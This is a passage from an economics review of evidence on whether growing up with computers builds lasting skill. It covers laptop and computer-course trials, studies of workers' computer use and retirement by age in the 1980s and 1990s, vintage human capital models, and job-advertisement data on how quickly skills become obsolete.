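The estimates suggest that about two-fifths of the gain carried over to ordinary computers. This ratio is rough, because the two tests may not be equally hard and the second estimate is uncertain. Some comparison schools had also begun to receive XOs by then, which would make both effects look smaller than they were. Still, after four years with a laptop, children were clearly better at using that laptop and at most somewhat better at using another computer of the same period. The difference between one generation of technology and the next is usually bigger than the difference between those two computers.

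*Do children benefit from internet access?* (Malamud, Cueto and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in Lima that randomly gave some children laptops with a fast internet connection and others laptops without one. The children with a connection became better at using the internet than those with only the laptop. The Romanian children did not improve at email or the web. Together, these results suggest that children become skilled at the things they use, and that general ease with technology adds little.

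The Romanian voucher study gives some support to Prensky's claim that computers change how young people think. Children in winning families did better on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. But the gain was much smaller when Malamud and Pop-Eleches compared only the families closest to the cutoff. In rural Peru, Cueto and colleagues found no significant effect on the same kind of test.

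They also used school records to follow the Peruvian children up to 2019. The laptop schools did no better than the others in national tests of second-graders between 2009 and 2016. The estimates are precise enough to rule out gains of more than 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading, whereas the Butte estimates were too imprecise to rule out small effects. The share of children who moved up a grade each year was one percentage point lower in the laptop schools.

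The 2024 version of the study also found some evidence that pupils with laptops were less likely to finish primary or secondary school on time, but it was weak after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The later version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effect on finishing either level of school, on secondary school results or on going to university. Only about 6% of these children went on to higher education, so the laptops had little chance to affect careers by that route. Neither version covers earnings.

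### Teaching computing instead of giving out computers

In Peru, the laptops came with little teaching. Teachers in the laptop schools were more likely than other teachers to have had training, but their digital skills did not improve, and they used computers in class for less than one extra hour a week. According to *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a Cato Institute brief based on this research, gains from technology in developing countries have often come from structured teaching, such as guided lessons after school.

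The best evidence on earnings comes from Maryland, where a 2018 law required every public high school to offer at least one approved computer science course by the 2021–22 school year. Many schools started earlier, in different years. *Computer Science for All?* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2024) used these differences in timing to compare otherwise similar students with and without access to a course. Students already at a school when it introduced its first course could not have chosen the school for that reason, so the paper compared them with earlier students there. It then subtracted the change over the same years at schools that did not yet have a course. The main sample was 50,507 students at 58 schools, which had higher shares of low-income and Black students than the state as a whole.

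Introducing a computer science course raised the share of students who took one by 6.2 percentage points. Most students who enrolled took only one course. Among students who took a course because their school had begun to offer it, the chance of choosing computer science as a first-year college subject rose by about 10 points, from under 2%. The chance of graduating in it rose by 5.5 points, from 0.4%. Liu and colleagues found no clear change in the chance of finishing high school or getting a degree of any kind.

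Liu, Conrad and Blazar also found that students at schools that introduced a computer science course were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have a job at age 24 and earned about 8% more. These are the effects of being offered a course, whether or not the student took it. Fortune (2025) reported the 8% as the gain for students who take a class, and 14% for students who are low-income, Black or female. *High school computer science impacts college majors and increases earnings* (2024), the researchers' own summary, attributes the better early careers to exposure to computer science.

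The difference matters because the 8% is hard to believe as an effect of the courses alone. If only the students drawn into a course benefited, about 6 in every 100 students would account for an 8% rise in the average pay of all 100, so each of the 6 would have to earn more than twice as much as they otherwise would have. Extra computer science degrees can't explain the rise either, because the figures imply only about one more degree for every 300 students offered a course. The larger gains for girls and Black students are even more puzzling, since both groups were less likely to take the courses.

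The pay estimate may be too high by chance, or because schools that introduced computer science improved in other ways at the same time, such as by hiring better teachers. It covers only the first years of work and only jobs that appear in Maryland's records. The evidence that the courses lead some students to computer science degrees is much stronger than the evidence that they raise pay, although those few students could be expected to earn more.

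Teaching can also build skill in much younger children. Shimizutani, Taguchi and Yamada (2025), in *The impact of computer science education in primary schools*, tested lessons with educational robots in a randomized trial in Basra, Iraq. The lessons improved girls' computational thinking, especially for those who had been doing badly, but had no clear effect on boys. Adding a mathematics app brought further gains.

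The earnings figures are not enough to conclude that teaching raises pay and access to a computer doesn't. An 8% gain at Butte College would have been about $225 a quarter, well inside the range that the trial could not rule out. The students also differed in age, as the Marylanders were teenagers and the Californians were 25 on average. Nobody has randomly given some young people a computer and others a course and then compared their pay.

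A better reason to prefer teaching is that it can change what young people go on to study. Winning a computer at Butte did not change which subjects students took, but a single course in Maryland drew some students into a field they would otherwise have avoided. If choice of field affects pay more than ease with computers does, lessons are more likely than owning a computer to help young people's careers. The digital native thesis, by contrast, says that young people gain their advantage without being taught.

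The evidence partly supports the claim that early access builds skill. Romanian and Peruvian children got better at using computers when they were given access to them. But most of the Romanian families near the cutoff would not otherwise have had a computer, and the rural Peruvian schools had almost none, so these studies can't show how much another device adds for a child who already has several. If it adds little, that would help explain how average ICILS scores could fall while computer use rose. The studies also mainly tested how well children could operate a computer, so they don't show that owning one makes children better at judging what they read on it.

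The claim that skill carries over to later technologies and to work has much weaker support. Some skill probably carried over from the XO to ordinary computers, but the Butte trial found no sign that computer skills raised pay, and no trial has tested whether children with early access to one technology learned the next one faster. The Peruvian schools may soon allow a better test. Their second-graders of 2009 are now about 24, so researchers could check whether those who received laptops earn more, or have taken up AI tools faster, than those who did not.

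## Who took up computers at work in the 1980s and 1990s

The lotteries and vouchers gave young people computers, but hardly any of those studies followed them into jobs. The spread of computers through American and European workplaces is better documented, because it took about two decades and official surveys collected data on it as it happened. Workers of every age faced the same new technology at the same time.

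### The youngest workers did not lead

The Current Population Survey asked Americans in October 1984 and October 1989 whether they used a computer directly at work. Any computer with a keyboard counted, whether the worker wrote programs on it or typed letters. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991) breaks down the answers of more than 60,000 workers in each year.

| Age | Used a computer at work, 1984 | Used a computer at work, 1989 | Change in points |
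|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 19.7% | 29.4% | +9.7 |
| 25 to 39 | 29.2% | 41.5% | +12.3 |
| 40 to 54 | 23.6% | 39.1% | +15.5 |
| 55 to 65 | 16.9% | 26.3% | +9.4 |

The youngest workers used computers less than workers aged 40 to 54, and the gap grew from 4 percentage points in 1984 to 10 in 1989.

The youngest people in the 1989 survey were born around 1971, so none of these workers was a digital native by the usual 1980 cutoff. The figures therefore can't show whether growing up with computers helps. They do show that young people were not the first to take up computers in American workplaces of the 1980s, contrary to the belief that they are the first to take up any new technology.

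Workers used a computer if their employer had bought one for that job, and young people tended to have other jobs, so their lower use does not mean they were worse with computers. A skilled 20-year-old who stacked shelves would have counted as a non-user. In 1989, 48% of white-collar workers used a computer, compared with 12% of blue-collar workers. The share was above 60% in banking and insurance and below 15% in farming and construction. It was also twice as high among college graduates as among people who had stopped at high school, and many workers under 25 had not had time to finish a degree.

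Education was only part of the explanation. When Krueger adjusted for schooling and personal characteristics, the likelihood of using a computer still rose over the first 15 years of working life and then fell. Someone who started work at 18 would have been most likely to use one at about 33, and a college graduate at about 37.

### Why employers gave computers to better-paid workers

A computer that saves time is worth more to an employer when its user is paid more. Suppose a computer costs $1,500 a year and saves its user a tenth of the working day. For a clerk paid $10,000 a year, it saves $1,000, which is less than it costs. For a manager paid $30,000, it saves $3,000. The employer gains by buying one for the manager but not for the clerk, even if the clerk would learn to use it faster. Pay usually rises with age for much of a career, so on this reasoning many of the first computers would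 have gone to people in their thirties and forties.

*Do Older Workers Have More Trouble Using a Computer Than Younger Workers?* (Borghans and ter Weel, 2002) used British data and found that computer use did not depend on age after accounting for wage costs and the tasks in each job. *Computers, skills and wages* (Borghans and ter Weel, 2011) later found that wages and tasks had a larger effect than workers' skills on who got a computer.

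Borghans and ter Weel found that older workers had fewer computer skills than younger ones, but the main divide was between workers in their twenties and everybody else. A 35-year-old's skills were closer to a 55-year-old's than to a 25-year-old's. This is the closest thing to a generation gap in the early research on computers at work, but it does not match the usual 1980 cutoff for digital natives, because most people in their twenties when the paper appeared were born before then. They may have been more skilled because they learned more about computers at school, or simply because they were young. Borghans and ter Weel also found that older workers' lack of computer skill did not lower their wages.

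Their findings don't show that older workers used computers as well as younger ones. A survey of printing firms and wholesalers, reported in *ICT and older workers*, found that older workers used information technology less than younger ones, used simpler applications and had more difficulty with them. The survey covered only two industries, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem was. Still, cost can explain why a 55-year-old has a computer at work but not how much that worker gets out of it.

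### Whether employers paid for computer skill

If employers paid more for computer skill, the spread of computers would have raised the pay of workers who had it relative to those who did not. In 1989, computer users earned 38% more per hour than non-users. The gap fell to 21% after Krueger adjusted for education, experience, sex and similar factors, and to 14% after he also compared people in the same kind of occupation. He concluded that using a computer at work raised pay by roughly 10 to 15%.

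Krueger tested in several ways whether employers were simply giving computers to their best workers. People who used a computer only at work earned about 18% more than those who used none, while people who used one only at home earned 7% more. If computer use were just a sign of talent, the two gaps should have been about the same size. Among young workers with only a high school education, those who used a computer at work earned about 11% more, and this gap hardly changed when he adjusted for their test scores and school grades.

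Krueger also telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities. The 83 that responded estimated that a secretary with computer skills typically earned $12.77 an hour, and an otherwise identical secretary without them $9.14. But the agencies were reporting what they thought employers paid, and the gap was several times larger than the one he found among secretaries in the national survey.

In 1989, the computer task associated with the highest pay was email, which was not a rare skill. Krueger suggested this was because senior executives often used it. By the same reasoning, computer skills in general can look valuable because of what office workers are paid.

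The economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke made this objection in 1997 with German data. They found that people who used a pencil at work earned a wage premium similar to the one for computers. Employers do not pay extra for skill with a pencil, so pencil use must have been a sign of people or jobs that were well paid anyway, and the same could be true of computer use.

The pencil comparison later became somewhat less persuasive. By 1998 and 1999, pencil users in the German survey no longer earned more than other workers, but computer users still did. *Returns to pencil use revisited* links this to the way computers, unlike pencils, moved occupations away from routine tasks and towards analysis and dealing with people. This suggests that computers did affect pay, but it is not evidence that employers paid for skill in operating them. A worker who analysed accounts well may have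 become more valuable once a computer did the adding up, even if it took only an afternoon to learn.

Winning a computer in the Butte College lottery did not raise students' pay, which is also evidence that the premium was not entirely a reward for skill. Krueger's calls to the employment agencies suggest why the skill may not have stayed scarce for long. About 62% of the agencies trained workers before their placements began, and nearly all of these agencies paid for the training, even though a temporary worker could leave at any time. They probably would not have done so if basic word processing had taken adults long to learn.

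### Old age or approaching retirement

Workers over 55 were the least likely to use a computer in both of Krueger's surveys. Age itself may explain this, or these workers may have had too few working years left to make learning worthwhile.

Friedberg (2003), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, favoured the second explanation, retirement. If workers fell behind because of ageing or the years since they left school, computer use should have declined steadily through middle age, whereas if retirement was the cause, it should have stayed level for most of a career and dropped near the end. In a 1999 draft, Friedberg reported that use was fairly flat over most ages and fell only among the oldest workers. Krueger's 1989 figures show a similar pattern, with 42% using computers at ages 25 to 39, 39% at 40 to 54, and 26% above that. The way computer use spread over time also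 suggested to Friedberg that most workers, old or young, learned to use computers when their jobs required it.

This pattern could reflect either approaching retirement or a decline in the ability to learn new software, which might also begin only in the mid-fifties. Nearly everyone close to retirement is also old, so to separate the two explanations a researcher needs something that brings retirement closer without making people older.

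Spitz (2005), in *The Effects of Changes in the Unemployment Compensation System*, studied a series of German reforms that let older people claim unemployment benefits for longer. Until the end of 1984, everyone could claim for up to 12 months. By the early 1990s, people over 53 could claim for 32 months. Someone who lost a job at 55 could live on benefits until a pension began, so the reforms in effect shortened the working life of many people in their fifties. A reform in April 1997 reversed part of the change.

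| Survey | Longest benefit period, under 42 | Longest benefit period, over 53 | Computer use at work, under 50 | Computer use at work, over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 12 months | 12 months | 7% | 3% |
| 1985/86 | 12 months | 18 months | 19% | 14% |
| 1991/92 | 12 months | 32 months | 37% | 25% |
| 1998/99 | 12 months | 28 months | 56% | 50% |

The gap in computer use between older and younger workers grew as benefits became more generous and shrank after the government cut them. Spitz compared each age group with workers under 42, whose benefits never changed, and adjusted for education, sex and occupation. For people aged 54 to 64, the gap was 3 points wider in 1985/86 than in 1979, 10 points wider in 1991/92 and 7 points wider in 1998/99. Spitz concluded that incentives mattered more than ability.

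The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The 1997 reform shortened the longest benefit period for the oldest group by only four months, from 32 to 28, which seems too little to halve the gap. Workers aged 44 to 48 had gained ten extra months of benefits by 1991/92, yet they kept up with younger workers after the same adjustments. Such a gap may also widen and close without any change in the law, because late starters catch up once most early starters have a computer. The American gap also peaked around 1990, although the German reforms did not apply there.

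Spitz also argued that older Germans had kept pace in 1979, when computers were hardest to use. The gap was small in percentage points, but workers over 50 were less than half as likely as younger ones to use a computer (3% compared with 7%).

The more persuasive German evidence is that many people learned to use computers late in their careers. Among employees who were 58 to 64 in 1998/99, the share using a computer at work was 17 percentage points higher than in 1991/92, when they were in their fifties. The rise was slightly larger than among people aged 44 to 48. Part of it must have come from non-users leaving work, since only 87% of non-users aged 50 to 62 in 1997 were still working a year later, compared with 94% of computer users. But people in their fifties could clearly learn to use a computer when they had a reason to.

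Friedberg found the same difference in departures in the United States, where people without computers were 25% more likely to leave work between 1992 and 1996. This could mean that computer skills kept people employed, or that people who planned to stay learned to use computers. To tell these apart, she looked at how common computer use was among younger workers in the same type of job. An older worker's retirement plans can't affect how many 35-year-olds in the occupation use computers, so if older people in high-use occupations also retired later, computers may have been the cause.

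Estimates of whether computer use delays retirement changed as the research went on. Friedberg estimated in an early version that using a computer lowered the chance of retiring by 30%, called the estimates inconclusive in a 1999 draft, and by 2001 again held that computer use directly made retirement less likely. When Spitz applied the method to Germany, the effect was clear for only about two years and faded further after adjustment for education and sex. The method has a weakness in both countries, because the occupations in which younger people use computers are mostly desk jobs, which are easier than bricklaying to keep doing at 63, with or without a computer.

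### Whether experience helped or got in the way

Economists have often expected new technology to favour the young, because some of what experienced workers know applies only to old methods. But experience can also make a new tool more useful. An accountant who understands a company's finances can do more with a spreadsheet than a newcomer who knows only the software.

Weinberg (2002), in *New technologies, skills obsolescence, and skill complementarity*, found signs of both obsolescence and complementarity among American men. Among college graduates, young workers adopted computers most intensively, and the extra pay for experience stayed flat. Among high school graduates, experienced workers adopted computers most intensively, and the extra pay for experience grew.

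The split may depend on where people learn their trade. Young graduates could bring recent training from college, while older graduates had to replace part of what they knew. High school graduates learn most of their trade on the job, so the experienced ones had more knowledge to draw on when using a computer. Men without degrees may instead have reached jobs with computers only after years of work, for instance by becoming supervisors. In that case, experience helped them get the job but may not have helped them use the computer. The result also leaves out women, who were more likely than men to use computers at work (43% compared with 32% in 1989).

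In *Experience and Technology Adoption*, Weinberg (2004) reported that computers complement existing skills, but that young workers are better able to adapt to new technologies. Both can be true if experienced workers start with more useful knowledge and young workers change their habits more easily. Whether the older or the younger worker has the advantage then depends on the job.

Weinberg found that young workers adapt better, which supports part of the popular belief about youth and technology. But the finding offers little support for Prensky's claim about the cohort born after 1980, because its members were at most 23 when the study appeared in 2004.

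### What falling behind cost older workers

Older workers caught up, but many had left work by then. Hudomiet and Willis (2021), in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, followed computer use in 191 occupation groups from 1984 to 2017. They compared workers aged 50 to 69 with workers aged 40 to 49 who had the same kind of job and similar education, and called the difference in computer use a knowledge gap. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021), gives the example of secretaries in 1992. If 70% of those in their forties and 60% of those over 50 used word processors, the gap would be 10 percentage points.

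The term "digital native" implies that older workers who did not use a computer did not know how. Some may have known how but had a boss who preferred typewritten letters. The workers who were ahead of them were not young, since those in their forties in 1989 were born in the 1940s and had also learned to use computers as adults.

The age gap in computer use at work was widest in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and it was largest in skilled occupations, which computerized first. Among high school graduates it peaked later and stayed smaller. Computer programmers never had an age gap, but older workers were still behind around 2010 among property managers, supervisors of mechanics and some sales workers. In most occupations the gap had closed by the mid-2010s.

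Hudomiet and Willis then looked at what happened to older workers in years when the gap in their occupation was large. The figures below are for a gap of 10 points, which was not unusual in skilled occupations around 1990. In a normal year, about 8% of workers aged 50 to 69 left the labour force.

| Workers aged 50 to 69 | Extra share leaving the labour force each year | Annual pay of those who worked all year |
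|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2 points | 2 to 3% lower |
| Women | 1.8 points | about 6% lower |
| Men | 0.7 points | no clear change |
| Some college education | 1.9 points | about 6% lower |
| College graduates | 1.1 points | no clear change |
| Office and administrative workers | 2.4 points | about 6% lower |

These are averages over everyone in the group, including the many older workers who used computers. If the whole effect fell on the 10% who didn't use them, their chance of leaving in a given year would have risen from about 8% to about 20%, and those who stayed would have earned about a quarter less. A lack of computer skills alone seems unlikely to explain effects that large. Some of the effect probably fell on older workers who used computers but struggled with them, or came from other changes in the same offices.

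Hudomiet and Willis also used the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that follows older Americans over time. A 10-point gap when people were in their late fifties was associated with about nine months less work by the age of 65. Older workers in occupations with a large gap were also more likely to move from full-time to part-time jobs, but no more likely to move into lower-paid occupations. This suggests that many of those who could not keep up left work instead of switching to simpler jobs.

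Women lost more than men, and Hudomiet and Willis suggest that they may have been less likely to learn to use computers. This is doubtful, at least for women as a whole, because Krueger found that women were more likely than men to use computers at work. A better explanation may be that so many women worked in offices. Secretaries had little choice about using a word processor once their firm had bought one, and computers also eliminated some of their work.

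People who already planned to retire may not have bothered to learn to use computers, as Friedberg argued, so the gap between older and younger workers could be partly a result of early retirement. Hudomiet and Willis reduce this problem by comparing older workers with those in their forties in the same occupation and year, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally. They can't remove the effect of changes aimed only at older workers. For example, a firm that offered early retirement when it reorganized its offices would have produced both a gap and more departures.

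Bartel and Sicherman (1993), in *Technological Change and Retirement Decisions of Older Workers*, found that American men retired sooner when technological change in their industry sped up unexpectedly. In industries where change was always fast, their results were consistent with the idea that continual training keeps people at work longer. Computers surprised people who had chosen their occupations in the 1950s, but not those who started work in the 1980s.

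The workers who closed the gap were also too old to be digital natives. Those aged 50 to 69 in 2015 were born between 1946 and 1965, and most had first used a computer as adults. By 2015 they used computers at work about as often as workers in their forties in the same occupations. Hudomiet and Willis also grouped people by the decade in which they started work, from the 1950s to the 2000s. The groups began at very different levels, but computer use at work levelled off at about 60 to 70% in one group after another.

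Some of this convergence came from non-users leaving work, and the share of people who use a computer does not measure how well they use it. Still, most workers who stayed seem to have learned what their jobs required, whatever their birth year. The age gap lasted longer at home, where no employer required people to use a computer. Among workers with no more than a high school education, older ones were still behind younger ones in home computer use in the latest surveys.

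## Why skills become tied to one generation of technology

In most occupations, older Americans took until the mid-2010s to use computers at work as often as people in their forties. Economists can explain such a delay without assuming that older people learn more slowly. Their explanation starts from the idea that some skills are useful only with the tools on which people learned them. When word processors replaced typewriters, typists could still use their speed but no longer needed their skill at lining up carbon paper. Economists call each generation of a technology a vintage. Vintage-specific human capital is skill that is useful with one vintage and loses value when the next replaces it.

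### How old and new technologies exist side by side

Chari and Hopenhayn (1991), in *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology*, set out the standard model, in which better technologies keep arriving and each requires its own skills. According to Kredler (2007), in *Experience vs. Obsolescence*, people in the model work for two periods. They choose a vintage of technology and learn it as beginners in the first period, then use what they learned as experienced workers in the second.

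Beginners may not choose the newest technology, even though it is the most productive, because an established technology has many experienced workers and beginners produce more alongside them. Beginners therefore earn more at first in an established technology, but their pay grows faster in a new one. The figures below are invented and ignore interest.

| Technology | Pay as a beginner | Pay with experience | Total |
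|---|---|---|---|
| Established | $30,000 | $36,000 | $66,000 |
| New | $26,000 | $40,000 | $66,000 |

A young person earns the same total with either technology, so some young people choose each. If the new one offered a higher total, more beginners would learn it until skill with it became less scarce and its later pay fell. An older worker who already knows the established technology has only one period left, and would earn $36,000 by staying with it or $26,000 by starting again as a beginner. Therefore, only young people learn the new technology, even though young and old are equally good at learning.

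In Chari and Hopenhayn's model, the use of a technology peaks some time after it appears, because people keep taking up older technologies while there are experienced workers to join. Faster technological change shifts skilled workers towards newer technologies. Kredler shows that people eventually stop using a technology, once even its most productive workers would earn no more than a beginner with the newest one.

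An earlier paper, *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Structural Unemployment* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1986), used the same reasoning to explain some unemployment. A specialist without a job may prefer looking for another that uses the old skill to taking unskilled work with the newest technology. To an outsider, this could look like an inability to adapt.

The argument doesn't depend on workers getting old. In the model in *Experience vs. obsolescence* (Kredler, 2014), workers live forever, yet their pay still rises as they learn, comes under pressure as their technology ages, and drops sharply when they switch to a new one. Pay falls because a skill that was scarce when the technology was young becomes common, not because workers forget it. The drop at the switch is probably too sharp to be realistic, since the 2007 draft assumes, to keep the mathematics manageable, that workers lose all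 their experience when they change technologies.

### Who gains from retraining

Suppose that a course in a new technology costs $15,000 and raises pay by $2,000 a year. Because money in hand can earn interest, later raises are worth less today. At a 4% interest rate, $2,000 due in ten years is worth about $1,350 now. The total raise is therefore worth about $37,300 today to a 30-year-old who will work for another 35 years, and about $12,000 to a 58-year-old with seven years left. Even if both learn equally well, only the 30-year-old gains from the course. Anyone with less than about nine years of work left would lose money on it.

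Experienced workers also give up part of the pay they earn from their old skill. In the table below, newcomers to the occupation get the $2,000 raise at once. Experienced workers earn $3,000 a year less than before for three years while they learn the new skill, and $2,000 a year more than before after that. Everyone retires at 65.

| Age | Value of the change in pay to a newcomer | Value to an experienced worker | Who takes the $15,000 course |
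|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $37,300 | $23,500 | Both |
| 45 | $27,200 | $13,300 | Only the newcomer |
| 58 | $12,000 | −$1,900 | Neither |

The two 45-year-olds have the same ability and the same number of working years left, but they make different choices because only one of them has an old skill to lose. Most newcomers to an occupation are young, so in ordinary data this effect of experience would look like an effect of age.

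The price of the course matters most in the middle of a career. If the employer paid for it, the experienced 45-year-old would take the course, but the experienced 58-year-old would still turn it down. This is consistent with Friedberg's finding that computer use fell only among the oldest workers.

### How much skill carries over

These examples assume a fixed cost of switching, but the cost depends on how much of the old skill is useful with the new tool. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, treat skill as knowledge of the best way to use a particular tool. Their model gives a worker's expected output as

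γⁿ × (1 − *w* − *x*)

where *n* is the number of times the worker has moved up to a better tool, and each tool has γ times the potential of the one before. The worker's remaining uncertainty about how to use the tool is *x*, which shrinks with practice, and *w* is error that no amount of practice removes. A switch to the next tool changes *x* into α*x* + *e*. The worker carries over a share α of the old uncertainty, and *e* is new uncertainty that practice on the old tool could not have reduced. The larger *e* is, the less an expert's skill carries over.

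The figures below use γ = 1.5, *w* = 0.3 and α = 0.5, with *x* = 0.02 for an expert and 0.3 for a beginner. Flawless work on the first tool would score 100.

| Worker | Output this year with the old tool | With the new tool, if little skill carries over (*e* = 0.25) | With the new tool, if most skill carries over (*e* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 68 | 66 | 96 |
| Beginner | 40 | 45 | 75 |

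If little skill carries over, the expert produces more this year by staying with the old tool, and the beginner produces more by switching. A beginner who keeps switching will produce about 82 next year, while the expert will still produce 68. Jovanovic and Nyarko call this overtaking, and show that a worker can be so good with one technology that switching never seems worthwhile. If most skill carries over, the expert switches too and stays ahead. Whether the beginner overtakes the expert therefore depends on how different the new tool is, even though neither has a special talent for technology.

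The expert in this example considers only the current year. *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Karp and Lee, 2000) added agents who care about the future and found that overtaking never happens if they are patient enough. The expert would lose only two points of output in the first year and be well ahead by the second, so switching makes sense for someone with 30 years left to work but not for someone retiring in December. Karp and Lee modelled firms that never retire, but the same reasoning applies to the retraining example. If so, experts in their thirties would gain in the long run by switching to a much better tool, and those who refuse are probably short of money, information or time to practise.

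Evidence on how much skill carries over is scarce. In the Peruvian school trial, about two-fifths of the gain in skill with the XO laptop carried over to ordinary computers. For adults at work, economists have mostly inferred skill transfer from wages. In *Technological Acceleration, Skill Transferability, and the Rise in Residual Inequality*, Violante (2002) argued that workers can transfer less of their skill from old machines to new ones when machines improve faster. Equipment began to improve faster in the early 1970s. In Violante's model, this explains about 30% of the growth in American pay inequality among workers with the same education and other recorded characteristics, because equally able people ended up working with machines of different quality.

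The model also predicts that people who lose their jobs will lose more pay than they used to, and Violante found support for this in the data. But these losses could have grown for other reasons, such as weaker trade unions. The 30% is an estimate of how much the mechanism could explain, and doesn't show that skills failed to transfer.

### When experience helps

Experience can also make a new tool more useful, as Weinberg found with computers. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's terms, *e* was small for an accountant who took up spreadsheets, because most of the job was still accounting.

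Experienced workers can also decide which young people learn an established technology. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1994), in *The Transfer of Human Capital*, cite a survey of about 2,000 employers in which new workers spent at least five times as many hours watching others work as in formal training. In their model, older workers sell this kind of training by letting younger ones help them. Some older workers use methods that a beginner would never guess, and they train nobody because a beginner's mistakes would cost them too much. Young people whom nobody trains start new technologies instead. Some young people may therefore pioneer a technology because they had no one to teach them the old one.

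New technologies may also favour educated people more than young people. *New Technologies and Inequality* (2025) reports that demand for skill reverses as technologies age, so graduates' advantage in using them shrinks. If so, a 45-year-old graduate might take up a new tool more easily than a 20-year-old who left school at 16.

A new technology can also make work easier. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish AI that speeds up tasks from AI that simplifies or fully automates them. If a tool simplifies a task, people need less skill to start again with it, so switching is easier for everyone. But it also makes experienced workers' old skills less valuable, because beginners can now do the same task.

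### Young people can lead without being better at technology

Prensky's thesis and the theory of vintage-specific skill both predict that young people will often be the first to use a new technology, but they differ on what happens when the next one arrives. Digital natives should lead again if their fluency lasts, but if they led only because they had little to lose, they will have built up skills of their own by then and will be the ones who hesitate. *The Economics of New Blood* (2003) describes this as rivalry between generations, in which each new group of workers makes the knowledge of older ones relatively obsolete.

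A 22-year-old who learned to make web animations with Adobe Flash in 2002 had an advantage over a 45-year-old who had spent two decades designing for print. By 2019, employers had almost stopped asking for Flash. The Flash designer, still a digital native by the usual definition, was then 39 and had a career's worth of skill to lose.

### What job advertisements show

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, measured how quickly employers' skill requirements change. They used job advertisements that Burning Glass Technologies, a labour market data company, had collected from more than 40,000 online job boards and company websites. The company's software converted the text of each advertisement into a list of skills, from "detail-oriented" to the names of programming languages. Deming and Noray analysed 22.7 million advertisements from 2007 and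 2019, which mentioned 15,003 different skills, with an average of nine per advertisement.

The study counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in job advertisements in 2019 and was absent or 20 times rarer in 2007. It counted a skill as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and was absent or at least five times rarer in 2019. It compared advertisements from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, so that a change in which firms advertised online would not look like a change in the work.

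About 29% of advertisements in 2019 listed at least one new skill, including 47% of those for computer and mathematical jobs and fewer than 20% in education, law and social services. Computing skills also became obsolete fastest. About 16% of computer and mathematical advertisements in 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Demand for specific software accounted for about a third of all the change. Python and R were among the fastest-growing programs, while Flash and the page-layout program QuarkXPress were among those that became obsolete.

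Deming and Noray also scored each occupation on how much its skill requirements had changed. For each skill, they calculated the change between 2007 and 2019 in the share of the occupation's advertisements that mentioned it, then added up the changes, counting rises and falls alike. If the share mentioning Flash fell from 10% to zero and the share mentioning Python rose from 5% to 35%, the two skills would add 0.1 and 0.3 to the score.

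| Occupation | Rate of skill change, 2007 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Computer occupations | 4.80 |
| Advertising, marketing and sales managers | 4.04 |
| Engineers | 3.77 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 3.44 |
| Average of all advertisements | 3.01 |
| School teachers | 1.64 |
| Drivers | 1.27 |

The method probably understates change in licensed professions. A hospital doesn't need to list a new technique if it knows that medical schools now teach it. Deming and Noray found that their main results held when they excluded education and healthcare jobs.

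Outside computing and engineering, 29% of advertisements for entry-level jobs asked for a new skill, compared with 24% of advertisements for jobs that required four or more years of experience. In computing and engineering, the share was about 41% at every level, including jobs that required at least 12 years' experience. Employers were therefore asking people who had started work by 2007 for skills that hardly existed then, which suggests that adults can learn such skills in mid-career.

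### A race between learning and obsolescence

Deming and Noray's model treats a career as a race between learning on the job and losing skills to change. Pay in year *t* of a career is

*w* × [*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*] × (1 − *d*)^(*t* − 1)

where *w* is the rate that the career pays for skill, *H* is the skill a graduate brings from college, *a* is how much the graduate learns each year, and *d* is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. In the invented example below, graduates in both careers learn a tenth of their starting skill every year. The slow career replaces 1% of its tasks a year and the fast one 2%, but the fast one pays 40% more at the start.

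| Time since starting work | Slow-changing career | Fast-changing career | Fast career's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $70,000 | 40% |
| 10 years | $90,400 | $114,400 | 26% |
| 20 years | $122,700 | $140,200 | 14% |

Pay rises in both careers, so workers in the fast-changing one may not feel that their skills are becoming outdated. They would notice only that friends in other fields were catching up in pay.

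The model also predicts that quick learners will be especially likely to leave fast-changing jobs, because more of what they learn there soon becomes useless. American surveys that follow people over time fit this prediction. At age 23, graduates who scored one standard deviation above average on an aptitude test were 4.9 percentage points more likely than average graduates to work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. At 34, the difference was 1.6 points.

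### How far the pay advantage falls

*STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), an early version of the research, reported that the high initial return to applied technical degrees fell by more than 50% in the first decade of working life. The published results, based on 2009 to 2017 data from the American Community Survey, a large official survey, show a smaller decline.

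| Graduates | Extra pay early in career | Extra pay later |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering majors, all jobs | about 45% | 33% at age 50 |
| Business majors, all jobs | about 38% | 20% at age 50 |
| Other majors in computing and engineering jobs | nearly 40% | 20% within a decade |

The pay advantage of a computing or engineering degree fell by about a quarter over more than 20 years. Only graduates in other subjects who worked in technical jobs lost half of their advantage in the first decade. Computer science and engineering majors who worked outside technical jobs saw their advantage grow with age. Deming and Noray conclude that relative pay declines in technical jobs and that the degrees keep their value.

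Many graduates leave these jobs. At 26, 59% of computer science and engineering majors worked in computing or engineering, but at 50 only 41% did. Management jobs outside technical fields account for almost all of the difference. Deming and Noray counted managers of engineers and of computer systems as technical workers, so the decline doesn't just reflect engineers promoted to run their own departments.

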